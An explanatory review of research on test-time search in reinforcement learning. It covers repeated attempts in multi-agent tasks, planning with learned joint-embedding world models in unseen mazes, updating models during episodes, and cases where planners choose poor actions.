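The largest reported gains from extra computation at test time come from agents that can try a problem many times before giving an answer. *Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies* (Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa et al., 2025) studied 17 tasks for teams of agents. In 13 of them, warehouse robots must deliver shelves without colliding. Two are battles based on the game StarCraft, and two involve wiring a circuit board without crossing wires.

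The researchers used three model-free methods to train policies until they stopped improving. They then gave each team 30 seconds on one GPU to work on a problem, with 64 attempts running in parallel, and compared four ways of using that time.

| Strategy | How it uses the time |
|---|---|
| Stochastic sampling | plays the problem repeatedly, sampling actions from the fixed policy |
| Beam search | extends partial attempts with several likely actions, plays each to the end and keeps the best |
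| Online fine-tuning | continues to train the policy on its attempts at this problem |
| COMPASS | looks for the best of many policy variants, which it learned in an extra training phase |

All four strategies run their attempts in copies of the real task and return the attempt with the highest true score. With the best strategy, teams scored on average 45% higher than the best policy in a single attempt. The gains ranged from 9.5% to 126%, with a median of about 36%. The 126% gain came from a large warehouse, where the normalised score rose from 0.39 to 0.89.

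COMPASS was usually the best strategy, but it had trained for another 100 million steps to learn its variants, so not all of its gain comes from search at test time. Stochastic sampling gives a cleaner comparison because it leaves the policy unchanged. In Craftax, a single-agent game, 30 seconds of sampling raised the score from 18.8% to 25.8% of the maximum.

Retrying can produce such gains without improving a single decision. Suppose a policy solves a particular problem once in every ten attempts. The chance that at least one of 64 independent attempts succeeds is

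$$1 - 0.9^{64} \approx 0.999$$

The teams usually made well over a thousand attempts in 30 seconds. The agent only needs to recognise its best attempt, and the real task gives the true score.

A search in a learned model has no such check, so the attempt that looks best may score highly because of a model error. A MuZero agent on an unseen level also can't undo its moves. Retrying suits problems like timetabling trains or routing circuit boards, where a good simulator exists and only the final plan matters. The chosen attempt must also work again when repeated, which it may not if the task involves chance.

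Searching with exact rules also differs from retrying. Extra-Deep Planning, for example, has the exact rules of the altered maze but still relies on an old value function to judge where its paths lead. Beam search avoids this reliance by playing every candidate to the end. *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search* (2025) describes a similar approach for robots. A pre-trained policy proposes sequences of actions, and the search runs that policy forward in a simulated world until the task is complete or time runs out. This search needs no value function, but the simulation has to stay accurate for much longer than in a shallow search.

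A more elaborate strategy can do worse than simply repeating attempts, even with exact copies of the task. Beam search failed on the circuit boards. Online fine-tuning had trouble matching plain sampling in some warehouses, because training reduces the time for attempts and can converge on a poor solution.

The study doesn't test generalisation the way the Procgen experiments do. The circuit-board and battle tasks generate random starting positions, so the exact problems may be new, but the policies had already trained on the same generators for at least 100 million steps. Chalumeau and colleagues leave tests outside the training distribution to future work.

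### Planning in new mazes

The best evidence on unseen levels comes from agents that plan in mazes and have no policy. Their joint-embedding model has an encoder that turns an image into an internal state and a predictor that computes the next internal state after an action. The training loss resembles MuZero's self-predictive loss, with added terms that stop the encoder from giving every image the same internal state.

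Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained such a model on recordings of random movement, without any rewards. At test time, the agent receives an image of the goal. It samples many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and looks for the sequence with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{t} \big\lVert h(\text{goal}) - \hat z_t \big\rVert$$

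Here $h$ is the encoder and $\hat z_t$ is the predicted internal state at step $t$. The distance to the goal replaces MuZero's value function. In the maze experiments, the agent replanned after every four steps.

The researchers compared this planner with five model-free methods that learn policies from the same kind of recordings. Each maze was a 4-by-4 grid with randomly placed walls, seen from above. The training data came from 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts but always totalled one million steps. At test time, the agents had to reach goals at least three cells away in 40 new layouts.

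When the agents trained and tested in one fixed maze, all six methods succeeded at least 97% of the time. The planner generalised to new layouts after training on only five, while the other methods failed. The model-free agents got worse as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes, but the planner still performed well.

One would expect this pattern if lookahead helps most in unfamiliar places. The fixed-maze result also rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model-free agents could not learn to navigate at all. One plausible explanation is that a model only needs to learn a local rule, such as "walls block movement", which is the same in every maze, while a policy has to learn which way to go, which can depend on the whole layout.

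However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. The planner has no policy, so the researchers couldn't test the same agent without search. Its networks may also have given it an advantage. These networks kept a 26-by-26 map of the maze and predicted each part of the next map from nearby parts of the current one, which makes local rules easy to learn. The model-free agents used the different network designs in their published implementations.

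Planning did worse than the model-free methods in a simpler environment with two rooms and a door that never moved. After training on plentiful, good recordings, the planner succeeded 80% of the time, while the model-free methods succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. The planner also took 13.4 seconds per episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for one of the model-free agents.

*Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) built on this work. They trained on five maze layouts and tested on others, with a tenth as many recordings as Sobal and colleagues had used for five layouts. Their main change was to train the encoder so that the distance between two internal states reflects how many steps separate them, which makes the distance an explicit value function. The planner started from 2,000 sampled variations of its action sequence.

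| How the encoder learned | Success in new mazes |
|---|---|
| Prediction, with a slowly updated copy of the encoder as target | 4% |
| Distance as a value function | 49% |
| Prediction, with terms against identical states (as in the 2025 study) | 54% |
| Value function whose distance can differ by direction | 63% |

Each figure comes from 80 attempts, so the gap between 54% and 63% is about seven attempts and could be chance, but the 4% is too low to be chance. The planning method was the same in every row, so a search that works reasonably well with one encoder can be nearly useless with another. Destrade and colleagues think their value functions are accurate for nearby states but not for distant ones. They didn't test an agent without search, so the table can't show how much planning contributes.

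### Correcting the model during the episode

The learned model may be the reason planning fails in about half of the new mazes. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AdaJEPA* by letting the model learn while the agent acts. They trained on 25 layouts on a larger, 8-by-8 grid and tested on five others, with goals three to five cells away. After each short sequence of real actions, the agent compares the result with its prediction, makes one small update to part of the encoder and predictor, and plans again.

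| Success in unseen mazes | Model stays fixed | Best updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that improves actions by gradient descent | 53.3% | 78.7% |
| Planner that samples 200 sequences in each of 10 rounds | 49.3% | 70.7% |

Because the planning budget was the same in both columns, errors in the learned model seem to explain many of the failures. The same search became much more useful once the agent had corrected some of those errors. Updating the encoder also changes how the agent measures the distance to the goal, so better predictions may not account for the whole gain. The choice of layers to update mattered too, and the researchers' default choice reached only 66.0% and 55.3%.

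Unlike MuZero, the updated planner learns from real moves in the test maze, so it combines planning in a model with learning from experience.

### Repair or better play?

The table sorts the main studies by the kind of evidence they provide.

| Study | Where the agent tries actions | Test levels | Same agent without search? | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (QWM) | learned model | familiar tasks | yes | play on familiar tasks |
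| Chalumeau and colleagues | copies of the real task | new problems from familiar generators | yes | best result of many attempts |
| Sobal and colleagues | learned model | unseen mazes | no, only other agents | generalisation of the whole agent |
| Destrade and colleagues | learned model | unseen mazes | no | planning, through a better encoder |
| Wang and colleagues | learned model | unseen mazes | no | planning, through a corrected model |

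None of the studies that compare an agent with and without search use held-out levels. The maze studies show that planning in a learned model can work on unseen levels, but they don't include this comparison. They also can't show that planning corrects a policy's mistakes, because their agents have no policy.

A small experiment could fill this gap. Researchers could train a policy and a dynamics model on the same five layouts, let the policy propose action sequences for the planner, and compare the policy with and without the planner in new mazes. If the policy failed alone but succeeded with the planner, the search would have corrected the policy's mistakes.

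### Where added search fails

Search can also fail on familiar tasks. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) took two published joint-embedding models and ran the planners' candidate action sequences in the real environment. A larger search helped. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, success with a single plan rose from 12.5% to 67.4% when the planner considered 9,000 sequences instead of 320.

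But the planners often found good plans without ranking them first. In a maze called PointMaze, the smaller search had a successful sequence among its last 64 candidates in 90% of episodes, but the candidate it ranked first succeeded in only 56%.

To find the cause, the researchers ranked the candidates again using the images the actions actually produced instead of the ones the model predicted. They measured how far the top candidate fell short of the best one, on a scale where 0 is a perfect choice and 1 is no better than picking at random. For one of the two models, the figure fell from 0.61 to 0.06 in PointMaze but only from 0.58 to 0.53 in Push-T. Wrong predictions therefore caused most of the bad choices in PointMaze, while in Push-T the distance to the goal was a poor way to rank candidates. The test follows the same logic as giving MuZero the exact simulator, and it shows that the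 main weakness can differ between tasks. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) reports a related problem in robots that generate predictions of the future: good actions were available, but choosing among them by scoring the predicted futures achieved little of the possible gain.

Sometimes the search fails to find a good sequence of actions. In one *Skill-JEPA* test, a simulated four-legged robot planned its way through a maze one raw action at a time. With each of three learned models, it reached goals two cells away in at most 1% of attempts. Planning over learned skills, each covering several actions, worked far better for nearby goals, but success fell to between 3% and 11% for goals four cells away.

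A high score with search doesn't prove the model is accurate. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) removed the policy, value and reward networks from trained TD-MPC2 agents and planned with the remaining dynamics model. Agents that had learned from images did much worse on two simple balancing tasks, so the removed networks must have been making up for the dynamics model's bad predictions. Those networks may also be wrong on an unseen level.

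Changes in the environment can reverse the model's ranking of two plans. In the examples from *JEPA-TTT* (2026), the physics changed after training, and a fixed model predicted a higher return for the plan that did worse. Updating the model on new experience restored the correct order.
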